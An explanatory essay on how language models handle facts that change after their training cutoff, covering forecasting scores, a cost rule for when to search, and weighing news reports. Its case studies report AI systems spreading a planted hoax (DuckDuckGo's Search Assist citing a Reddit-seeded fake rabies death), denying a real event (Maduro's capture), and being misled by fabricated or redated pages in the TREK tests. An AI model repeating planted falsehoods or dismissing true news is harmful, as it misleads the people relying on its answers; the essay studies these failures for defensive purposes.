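A model told to pretend that its training cutoff is earlier may still use what it learned about later events, which would make it look like a better forecaster than it is. Suppose 27% of a set of office-holders have left, and a model with no later knowledge gives each a 73% chance of still being in office. Its expected Brier score is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197. If it instead remembers the outcome for a fifth of them and is certain of those outcomes, its score improves to 0.158, although it is no better at predicting turnover. Pretended cutoffs are therefore useful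 for developing a test but shouldn't be used to judge how good a model is.

It is safer to test with real changes that happened after the cutoff, and test writers don't have to wait long for them. At the historical turnover rate of 0.24 per year, about 11% of national leaders change within six months, or about 21 of 186.

### Scoring credence instead of answers

Accuracy scores treat very different answers alike. When asked plainly about the changed wards, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers, so it scored nearly as badly as a model that had never learned of the reform. Yet 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually after the old one. A reader would learn of the change from such an answer, but software that takes the first name would record the old province.

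Accuracy also doesn't reward appropriate doubt. If two models both name an official who has left, one with 55% confidence and the other with 99%, both get the same score. A better test would have the model estimate the probability that a named person, such as Keir Starmer, still holds an office on a given date. The model wouldn't need to recall who held the office, so its score would depend mainly on how well it judges turnover.

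The tester should turn off search and put both the model's cutoff and the target date in the question, since models often ignore a date in the system prompt. Some control questions should use dates before the cutoff, when the named person was certainly in office, and others should name people who left office years ago. A model that doubts everything will do badly on the first kind. The tester also has to decide whether caretakers count. A question about Sweden's prime minister in October 2026, between Ulf Kristersson's resignation and his second term, could have two defensible answers.

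A model with a cutoff of September 2025 can estimate the chance that each of three leaders is still in office. For Starmer, the earlier estimate was 54%. Kristersson faced an election, and the earlier example of an incumbent with an even chance of losing gives him 47%. Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the main risk is death. He is 80, but politicians have lower death rates, so 95% is reasonable. The table compares these credences with two fixed habits. Each column after the outcome shows the squared difference between credence and outcome.

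| In office on December 5, 2026? | Outcome | Credences of 54%, 47% and 95% | 95% for everyone | 5% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keir Starmer | no | 0.54² = 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Ulf Kristersson | yes | 0.53² = 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Donald Trump | yes | 0.05² = 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Brier score (average) | | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the test had asked for names instead, a model with the credences in the first column would probably have named the same three people as a model that was 95% sure of each one, and both would have scored two out of three.

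Three questions are far too few to compare real models. Had Starmer stayed, the model that was 95% sure that each office-holder remained would have scored almost 0, compared with 0.16 for the more careful one. If each office-holder has a 73% chance of remaining, a tester needs about 130 independent offices to have an 80% chance of showing that credences of 73% beat credences of 95% at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that 73% beats 83% takes about 620. Ministers in one cabinet often leave together, so a test that includes whole cabinets needs more offices.

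The tester should also choose the offices before checking which ones have changed hands. Many tests contain roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged facts, which is fine for measuring accuracy but distorts a Brier score. If 27% of offices really change hands, a model that gives every incumbent a 73% chance of remaining is well calibrated and scores about 0.20. In a test where half the offices have changed, the same probabilities score 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Such a test would give better scores to models that doubt more than they should.

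## When a model should search before answering

A model that estimates a 73% chance that a minister is still in office can often look the answer up. But searching takes time and money, and it sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Whether the model should search depends on how these drawbacks compare with the risk of giving a stale answer.

### A rule for deciding

The decision depends on five quantities:

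- *p* is the chance that the remembered answer is stale.
- *L* is the cost of giving a wrong answer.
- *c* is the cost of searching, in the same units.
- *r* is the chance that a search corrects a stale answer.
- *e* is the chance that a search spoils a good answer.

If the model answers from memory, its expected cost is *pL*. If it searches, it pays *c*, keeps a stale answer with probability *p*(1 − *r*) and spoils a good one with probability (1 − *p*)*e*. It should therefore search if

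*pL* > *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*eL*

Dividing by *L* and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*c*/*L* + *e*) / (*r* + *e*)

Suppose a wrong answer is as bad as 100 needless searches, so *c*/*L* is 0.01. If *r* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.02, the threshold is 0.03/0.92, or about 3%. The table applies these values to a model whose information is 15 months old. It shows losses as a percentage of the loss from one wrong answer.

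| Question | Chance the answer is stale | Cost of answering from memory | Cost of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the head of government? (average tenure four years) | 27% | 27% | 5.2% |
| Is this man of 80 alive? | 7.1% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Is this man of 70 alive? | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| When did this composer die? (1750) | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |

The model should search for the head of government and the man of 80, but not for the composer, whose date of death can't change. The man of 70 is just below the threshold. The rule also works if *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong for any reason, so a model that only half remembers an obscure composer's birthplace should still look it up.

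If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 2.3%, and the man of 70 is worth a search. In a casual quiz where *c*/*L* is 0.1, it rises to 13%, and even the man of 80 isn't worth one. Higher stakes alone can't push the threshold below *e*/(*r* + *e*), which is 2.2% here, because they make spoiled answers more harmful too. A woman of 40 has only a 0.2% chance of having died, so an ordinary search would do more harm than good however much depends on the answer. A pension office would need a more careful search, such as one that checks a full date of birth against a death registry. If that reduced *e* to 0.001 and *c*/*L* were 0.0005, the threshold would be 0.17%, and she would be worth a search.

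The rule assumes that both kinds of wrong answer are equally bad. If declaring a living man dead is five times as bad as missing a death, *e* is multiplied by five in the formula and the threshold rises to 11%. That would rule out a search about the 80-year-old man, but a better response is to search and require stronger evidence before accepting a death notice.

The threshold also rises when a search is unlikely to find the answer. If a web search finds only 12% of deaths among private individuals, as the veterans' hospital records did, the threshold is 21%.

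*ToolGate* (2026), which applies the rule to models that use tools to examine images, traces the idea behind it to a 1966 paper by Howard on the value of information. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) has a version for question answering, in which a model retrieves if its accuracy after retrieval, multiplied by a discount factor that penalizes retrieval, is at least its accuracy without it. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives almost the same threshold as the example above.

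### What searching costs and how often it does harm

The value of 0.01 for *c*/*L* is probably a little low for a model that makes several searches. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) ran models from the same starting point with and without further search, on questions that need several facts from Wikipedia. In one set of 400 questions, further search raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. At $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost about 0.6 cents. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents, *c*/*L* is 0.029, which raises the threshold from 3.3% to 5.3%.

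Estimating *e* is harder. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had models describe 500 people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats, and scored each description for factual accuracy. Of the descriptions GPT-OSS-120B wrote from memory that scored below 0.9, 44% moved to a higher score band when the model was forced to search. Of those that scored 0.9 or more, 32% moved to a lower band. If *r* is 44% and *e* is 32%, the threshold would be 42% even if searching were free.

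That is too high for a question about who holds an office. A long description contains many claims, and one bad search result can lower its score without making the main point wrong. The models also received only short extracts from up to five search results. But the finding shows that 2% is an assumption and that *e* can be much larger.

Search can be especially harmful when a model already knows the subject well or the question is about the past. In a small experiment reported in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), web search raised the median error of numerical estimates by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that models with web search answered questions about recent law better than questions about older law, probably because search results tend to show the current version. A model asked what a statute required in 2015 should search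 for the version in force that year.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Within hours, Brian Barrett of *Wired* asked several chatbots about the attack. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right. Those two must have used outside information.

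In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, attributed the wrong answers Wired got from ChatGPT to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Wired had called the answers "expected behavior" because models know nothing about events after their training cutoffs, and the version it used had a cutoff of September 2024. But ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on January 5. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the tests.

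The Tow Center has the better explanation. Every chatbot in the test had a cutoff before January 3, so the cutoff can explain why they didn't remember the event, but not why some were right and others wrong. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it, which also points to a failure before the search.

The January 5 retest is weaker evidence than the same-day contrast between chatbots, because far more had been written about the capture by then and OpenAI may have changed the system. Marcus found that ChatGPT's answer was already correct a couple of hours after Wired's test, and suspected a quick fix. Neither test shows how often ChatGPT would have failed if many people had asked at the same moment.

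Maduro had been in power for over a decade, so a low prior probability of his removal was reasonable. But being asked about his capture was evidence that it had happened. With a prior of 0.5%, the probability would pass the 3% threshold if people were seven times as likely to ask the question after a real capture as without one. People ask about a president's capture far more often when it has just happened, so the chatbots should have searched even if they thought the claim was probably false.

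### How systems decide

A developer can write a fixed rule for each kind of question, using its hazard rate, λ, to calculate how old a model's information can be before the model should search. For a threshold *p*\*, that age is −ln(1 − *p*\*)/λ. The table uses a threshold of 3.3%.

| Fact | Hazard rate per year | Age at which to start searching |
|---|---|---|
| British prime minister, at the pace of 2016–2026 | 0.50 | 24 days |
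| National leader, historical average | 0.24 | 7 weeks |
| S&P 500 chief executive | 0.12 | 3 months |
| Whether a man of 80 is alive | 0.058 | 7 months |
| Whether a man of 70 is alive | 0.023, rising with age | 17 months |

Developers usually release a model at least four months after its training cutoff. By then the top three rows have all passed the threshold, so a rule like "always search for the current holder of an office" works almost as well as a separate calculation for each question. A fixed rule has trouble with questions nobody anticipated, such as the one about lead in factory workers' blood.

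A trained classifier can cover more kinds of question. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions, mostly from users of an AI chat assistant, and had linguists label each answer as lasting or changing. They translated the questions into seven languages and trained a small model on the labels. The model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.91, compared with 0.88 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for random guessing.

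The classifier wrongly treated some facts about living people as fixed, such as how many works Stephen King has written. It made the opposite mistake twice as often, for example by treating the area of Liechtenstein as changeable. That mistake usually does less harm, because it leads only to a needless search. A larger limitation is that the two labels don't show how quickly a fact changes. The classifier would put the price of gold and the name of the pope in the same group, though the price changes within seconds and a pope may serve for 20 years. It also lacks today's date and can't determine whether a person has died, which would make many facts about that person permanent.

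Pletenev and colleagues put 400 questions to GPT-4o and recorded when it searched. The best predictor of a search was whether the answer changes over time, with a correlation of 0.66 using the classifier's predictions and 0.77 using the linguists' labels. Measures of uncertainty reached at most 0.36, although these came from other models. GPT-4o's decisions apparently depended more on the kind of question than on doubt about the answer. This is sensible, because a model's confidence doesn't fall when a fact goes out of date.

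Many systems leave the decision to the model. Wu and colleagues compared this with never searching, always searching, and the best choice for each question in hindsight. These are some of the scores for factual accuracy, with the share of questions searched in brackets:

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
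| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |

For all seven models tested, always searching did at least as well as letting the model choose when to search. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the questions and gained nothing, so it was probably choosing the wrong ones. The hindsight scores exaggerate what better decisions could achieve, because if a model's score varies by chance between two attempts, taking the better one raises the average even when search makes no difference.

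Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier on each open model's hidden states to predict whether the model needed help. With this classifier, GPT-OSS-120B scored as well as it did when it always searched, but it searched for only 72% of the questions. A similar classifier trained to predict whether search would improve the answer did much worse. Ning and colleagues also found the benefit of search hard to predict. It varied widely between questions, but even after training on 1,100 questions, their best predictor explained less than 1% of the variation. Their predictors could identify hard questions, but not the ones that search would help with.

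Expired facts may be easier to look up, because a search for a well-known office usually finds the current holder. But a classifier trained to detect ignorance will miss them, because the model seems to have the answer. A probe trained on changed facts, like that of Elbadry and colleagues, is better suited to detecting them.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search. The model tries many approaches, and the training software rewards the better ones. *HiPRAG* (2025) rewards efficient searching as well as correct answers. It has the model answer each search query without searching, and counts the search as redundant if the answer is the same. A second model checks the steps where the first didn't search, and flags those with errors as missed searches. *SAAS* (2026) uses a related method and reports that a model with 3 billion parameters reached 45.8% accuracy,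 compared with 43.6% for the best earlier method, with 40% fewer searches.

This way of counting needless searches is risky for facts that can expire. If there is a 7% chance that an 80-year-old man has died, a search is worthwhile, but 93% of such searches will only confirm that he is alive, and the training software would count them as redundant. The training can still produce the right behaviour if the penalty for a redundant search is small compared with the reward for a correct answer, and if enough questions concern facts that changed after the model's cutoff. If none do, the model will learn that its memory of who holds an office is always right.

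### Searching too little and too much

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested whether commercial models search at the right times. They wrote 200 questions on familiar facts and 200 on news from November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' cutoffs. Each model could answer, search, or choose "not enough information". The table covers the three models whose searches the researchers could count with some confidence. Time words include years and words such as "recent" and "current".

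| Model | Familiar facts searched | News searched | News questions with a time word | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small was right 38 of the 39 times it searched. It didn't search on 152 news questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information", so it often seemed to detect that it lacked the information but still didn't use the tool. *MetaRAG* (2026) tries to fix this by training a model to base its searches on its own estimate of whether it has enough information.

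The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Mistral Small and Grok had instructions to search only for current or obscure information, which GPT-5 mini didn't receive because of a programming error. More importantly, these questions were about new facts, so the models had no answer to remember. "Who is the prime minister of Britain?" has a familiar answer and doesn't mention time, so models may search for it less often than the last column suggests.

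Searching too much has also been a problem. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no good answer, such as who will be the American president in 2075. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 56% to 69%, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined to answer fell from 55% to 48%. Most of o4-mini's improvement came from its first search, and its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches while its costs kept rising.

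Telling six models that a question might be unanswerable raised the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined from 50% to 60% and cut the cost per correct response by 24%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Developers should be careful with this remedy, because some of the unanswerable questions had false premises, and the capture of Maduro looked like a false premise to a model that relied on its memory. The test probably contains few true premises that look false from memory, since its answers depended little on recent events. Replacing a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

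A search doesn't guarantee a current answer either. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a model that searched for PayPal's chief executive, received 18 results and opened none of them. Errors like this lower *r* and so raise the threshold.

### Always searching or using a threshold

The simplest policy is to search whenever a question concerns the present. It doesn't require the model to estimate *p*, and it works whether or not the question contains a word like "current". It also avoids the worse mistake. With the values used above, a needless search is about 3% as bad as a wrong answer, while failing to search for a head of government is about 22% as bad.

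Deciding when to search is difficult because most facts, including the capital of France, are in some sense about the present. If 1,000 answers each have a 0.1% chance of being stale, a model that relies on memory will get about one wrong. Searching for all of them would introduce errors into about 20.

The table compares the policies on 400 questions, 100 each about heads of government, whether men of 80 are alive, whether women of 40 are alive, and composers who died long ago. The last column adds a penalty for searching, counting 100 searches as one wrong answer.

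| Policy | Searches | Wrong answers | Total cost in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Always search | 400 | 10.7 | 14.7 |
| Search above the 3.3% threshold | 200 | 6.9 | 8.9 |

The threshold does best here, but only because the model knows the right value of *p* for every question. If it wrongly skipped more than about 27 of the 100 searches for heads of government, always searching would be better. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast skipped 18% and 23% of the news questions without a time word, so they would do only slightly better than always searching, and Mistral Small would do far worse.

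A developer can get most of the benefit of both policies by requiring a search for every current office-holder, exempting facts that can't change, and letting the model estimate *p* for the rest. How wide the exemption should be depends on *e*. If better search tools reduced *e* from 2% to 0.2%, always searching would be the better policy if the model would otherwise skip more than about 10 of the 100 searches for heads of government.

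## How to weigh a report that something has changed

A search may return a page that contradicts what a model learned in training. The page could be real news, a hoax, or an old story with a new date. The model can use Bayes' rule to estimate whether the reported change happened. It starts with how likely the change seemed before the search, then adjusts for how much more likely the source would be to publish the report if it were true than if it were false.

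### A death report from two kinds of source

Suppose a page reports that a famous man of 80 died this week. The death rate for men of that age is 0.058 per year, so the prior probability that he died this week is 0.058/52, or about 1 in 900 (odds of 1 to 899).

Nobody seems to have measured how often news sites report real and false deaths, so these numbers are illustrative. An established outlet might report 95% of famous people's deaths within a week, and wrongly announce a given living person's death once in 100,000 weeks. If it follows 1,000 famous people, it would announce a false death about once every two years. The likelihood ratio for its reports is 0.95 × 100,000, or 95,000. An unknown site might report half of these deaths within a week and invent one for a given living person once in 100 weeks, for a ratio of 50.

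| Person | Chance of death in a given week | After a report from an established outlet | After a report from an unknown site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 80 | 1 in 900 | 99% | 5% |
| Man of 60 | 1 in 4,700 | 95% | 1% |
| Woman of 40 | 1 in 26,000 | 79% | 0.2% |

The 79% is probably too low. Newspapers write obituaries of old people in advance and sometimes publish one by accident, so their false death reports are mostly about old people. Typing errors in a death registry, by contrast, can affect anyone. Editors also check reports of surprising deaths more carefully.

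The prior and the likelihood ratio have to cover the same period. If the page has no date, the model might start from the 7.1% chance that a man of 80 has died in the 15 months since its training cutoff. But the chance that the unknown site invented his death at some point in those 65 weeks is 48%. Its likelihood ratio therefore drops from 50 to about 1, and the report is almost no evidence that he has died.

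These figures assume that the report concerns the right man, not a namesake, and that it really comes from the outlet it names. *No, Donald Trump isn't dead, and CNN didn't say he was* (O'Rourke, 2022) describes an Instagram image made to look like a CNN article headlined "Donald Trump dead at 76". An outlet's likelihood ratio applies only to pages on its own site, so a model that reads a screenshot should look for the original there.

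### Ten copies of one story

If two unknown sites independently reported the man's death, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 2,500 and the probability would rise from 5% to 74%. A third independent report would raise it above 99%. But if nine sites copy their story from a tenth without checking it, the probability stays at 5%. They would copy the story whether or not it was true, so once the model has counted the original, each copy has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

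A second report adds evidence only if its writer checked the story in a way that could have shown it was false, such as phoning the family. Copies can be hard to recognise because they may appear in reputable outlets in different countries. In September 2025, after a rumour that Trump had died, eNCA and The Guardian Nigeria both published *Trump health misinformation swirls despite denial*, and The Standard published *Trump dismisses 'fake news' after death, illness rumours go viral*. The three articles shared whole sentences, presumably from one news agency. They were accurate, but a model should count them as one source.

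When a rumour spread that Trump had died, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, counted about 104,000 mentions of the hashtag "Trump dead" on X, with 35.3 million views. Trump was alive, so the number of people repeating a claim can be a very poor guide to whether it is true.

Language models are vulnerable to this kind of repetition. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. Schuster's remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes how duplicated news misleads both models that judge claims and models that keep learning from new text.

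### When nobody reports a change

Finding no report of a death can be weighed in the same way as finding no death record. If *s* is the chance that a search would find a report if the person had died, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the person has died by roughly 1 − *s*. The table applies this to three 80-year-old men, each with a 7.1% chance of having died since the training cutoff. The values of *s* are again illustrative, except for the lowest, which matches the veterans' hospital records.

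| Man of 80 | Chance that a search would have found his death | Chance that he is dead if the search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| President of the United States | 99.999% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Retired local politician | 80% | 1.5% |
| Private individual | 12% | 6.3% |

Silence is close to proof that a president is alive, but it barely changes the estimate for a private individual.

The value for the president applies when a few days have passed, the search engine covers recent news, and reporters are free to publish. Ten minutes after a president's death, a lack of news reports means little. It also means less where the government controls the press and might hide a leader's death for a while.

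People sometimes treat a public figure's absence as evidence of death. PBS's *How Donald Trump's untimely and untrue death unfolded on social media* traces the 2025 rumour partly to Trump's schedule. He held a three-hour televised Cabinet meeting on August 26 and then had no public events for six days. A post on X claiming that he had died got 13.8 million views. A dead president would certainly have no public events, but a living one might also have none in about one week out of 20. That likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a prior probability of death of 1 in 900 to about 2%. The lack of any report from the journalists who follow the president every day would then lower it to almost nothing.

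### The rabies hoax

In June 2026, someone asked the search engine DuckDuckGo "when did trump die of rabies". Trump and Vice President JD Vance were both alive, but DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature, which writes short answers with AI, replied that Trump had reportedly died of rabies on June 7. It also said Vance had died of the same disease earlier.

The story that Trump had died of rabies began as a joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit group with about 45,000 members who post false claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) reports that WKNA49, a fake news site that looked like a local broadcaster's and was apparently run largely by AI, then published an article based on the group's posts. The article claimed that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had advised Trump that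 a bite from Vance would give him "superpowers". Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* recognised the story as false but still described WKNA49 as an official news channel, so the site's appearance could mislead people as well as AI systems.

Search Assist cited WKNA49 and a report from ABC News. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the ABC report was about a man's death from rabies in Ohio and did not mention Trump. So an answer with two sources, one of them reputable, depended entirely on WKNA49's fake article about a Reddit joke. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that Search Assist links to one or two sources for each answer, which leaves little room for corroboration.

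The wording of the question contributed to the error. A search for "Trump", "die" and "rabies" tends to return pages that contain the joke and to miss thousands of ordinary news stories about a living president, because they don't mention rabies. That search would have found the WKNA49 article whether or not the story was true. A question can still be a reason to search, as when people asked about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but the model should write its own query and leave the claim out of it.

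Several simple checks would have caught the mistake.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Open the cited pages | Only one of the two mentions Trump |
| Trace that page's source | A joke on Reddit |
| Search for news about Trump without "died" or "rabies" | Reports of his activities after June 7 |
| Look for consequences of the event | No new president, although the Speaker of the House takes over if both men die |
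| Look for other coverage | No major outlet has reported the death after more than two weeks |

Opening the cited pages is the easiest check because it needs no further search. The lack of other coverage is the strongest evidence against the report. Even if the fake site had the ratio of 50 used above, and a president's death had only a 99.999% chance of reaching a major outlet by then, the probability that Trump was dead would be less than one in a million.

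DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and promised updates, saying that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the models behind the company's AI tools, including small, cheap ones such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano. It isn't clear which model generated the answer or how many people saw it.

### Misled with the right page in hand

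Most conflicts between sources are less absurd, and they can mislead stronger models. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TREK, a set of tests built to find out where such errors arise. It uses 144 questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks, taken from three older tests: FreshQA (49), InfoDeepSeek (31) and SealQA (64). Some of the scores follow, with each model set to reason at length.

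| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.4 could answer almost half of the questions from memory, partly because its training text runs to August 2025 and only 21 of the questions concern 2026. It scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own web search, but 41.0% with a search tool called Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo's search, both lower than its score without search.

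To trace a failure, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the model's search had returned the reference page or another page with the same information. If it hadn't, a judging model decided whether the queries or the search results were at fault. The researchers then asked the question again, giving the tested model only the reference pages. If it still failed, it had misread the evidence. If it succeeded, they added back the other pages from its original search, and a new failure meant those pages had misled it.

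In 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 failures the researchers analysed, the model went wrong when it had the necessary information, either because it misread the information or because other pages misled it. In only 27.8% did it fail to find the information. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because the researchers tested both stages, finding the information and using it, for every failure. When the models had the information, conflicting evidence caused more errors than misreading did.

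The samples are small, apparently 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, judging by the published percentages and significance levels. The questions also favour this result, because SealQA revised each one until leading models consistently failed. Conflicting pages probably cause a smaller share of errors on ordinary questions about who holds an office. The method of tracing failures seems reliable, though, since two human reviewers agreed closely with its labels on 94 cases.

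Outdated answer keys account for many of the other apparent failures. GPT-5.4 got 43 questions wrong by the original key, but Hu and colleagues analyzed only 18 of them. They excluded failures caused by a faulty key or a grading mistake, so the other 25 were probably excluded for one of those reasons. The answer had changed for 76% of the faulty keys, and for another 10% the reference page no longer supported the key's answer. If GPT-5.4 was right in all 25 cases, its accuracy with search was close to 88% rather than 70%.

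### Why the newest page is a poor guide

Search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a version of the test with fixed sets of pages. Every set contained the reference pages, and most also had as many as 20 misleading ones. Some of these were outdated, and others were accurate but answered a slightly different question. The most adversarial sets also included old pages with new dates and copies of the reference pages edited to include a false answer.

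| Pages added to the reference pages | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated pages and answers to a different question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same kinds, plus redated and fabricated pages | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same pages with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages did the least harm. In the earlier tests that Hu and colleagues examined, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by choosing the newest. That rule fails in real searches. In one of their examples, the question is who has won the most Album of the Year awards, which sound engineers can win as well as performers. A 2026 page stating that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists is newer than the page with the answer, but it leaves out engineers. A site can also put today's date on an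 old article to attract readers.

Trusting the newest source works especially badly for reports of deaths, because a hoax about a living person will usually be newer than some of the accurate pages about them. A model should look for the date when a claim was true, which may differ from the date of publication. For example, a website could wait until December to republish a September 2026 article about Ulf Kristersson's resignation, after the Swedish parliament had confirmed him again.

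The models relied heavily on pages' dates and web addresses. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and unreliable pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Relying on dates and addresses is sensible when they are genuine, but a hoaxer can choose both. The invented addresses in the test, such as totally-real-news.info, were far more suspicious than WKNA49's, so the scores with addresses hidden may better indicate how the models would handle a well-made fake.

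With the addresses hidden, even a careful reader may be unable to identify the answers to some questions. Two people checked 30 questions and found none where the misleading pages made this impossible, but they did not check most of the set.

Accuracy under deliberate deception improved when a model first discarded pages that seemed irrelevant or unreliable, or that failed to meet the question's conditions. With redated and fabricated pages present and their addresses visible, accuracy rose from 43% to 58% for GPT-5.4 mini and 59% for Qwen. The models could therefore evaluate evidence better than they did when simply asked for an answer. With only natural conflicts, accuracy fell by about three points for each model, probably because the filter removed some useful pages.

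### Two tests of chatbots on false claims

Two tests of chatbots on recent false claims seem to have conflicting results. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutrally worded questions about claims it was investigating, just before it published each article. In five months it found 39 major errors and concluded that chatbots are not a foolproof way to check facts, particularly in breaking news.

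*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, by the American public broadcaster NPR, reached a more favourable result. NPR worked with NewsGuard, which supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and put all 30 to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled.

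NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The summaries let false stories pass unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did, and the chatbots less often.

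The two tests conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Full Fact reported 39 errors but not the number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate. Of those errors, 32 concern pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged aircraft window, and identifying an image is a different task from weighing written reports. Full Fact also reached the models through developer channels. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its own website debunked the same claims on a retest.

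Timing probably also matters. Full Fact asked its questions before it had published its own article, when little reliable material was available, and several chatbots later gave correct answers that cited the article. NPR, by contrast, asked about some stories that had been circulating for months. It cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. So a model should be more cautious about a story in its first hours, even if it handles older falsehoods well.

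Neither test can show whether a chatbot accepts surprising news that is true. A chatbot that denied all 15 of NPR's stories would have earned a perfect score. Full Fact did find some cases of chatbots rejecting true information. Gemini 3.1 Pro described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact check appeared. Grok corrected a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed he was not the mayor.

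### Rejecting news that is true

A model that believes nothing new will avoid every hoax, but it will also deny real changes, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture and Gemini 3 did with the current year. Such denials can start rumours. DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) describes a screenshot that several accounts shared after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in July 2024. In it, Meta's chatbot appeared to have searched and found nothing about an attempt that day. One of the accounts presented this as evidence of a "deep state" plot.

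A model can't determine whether an article is true by judging whether it sounds true. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), AI systems that forecast events were shown single articles about events after their cutoffs and could not distinguish invented news from genuine news. Discarding every passage they flagged as fake would remove a third or more of the real news. Trusting every passage was also dangerous, because one fake article among about 22 passages still reversed 39% to 46% of decisions, compared with 60% for a single retrieval.

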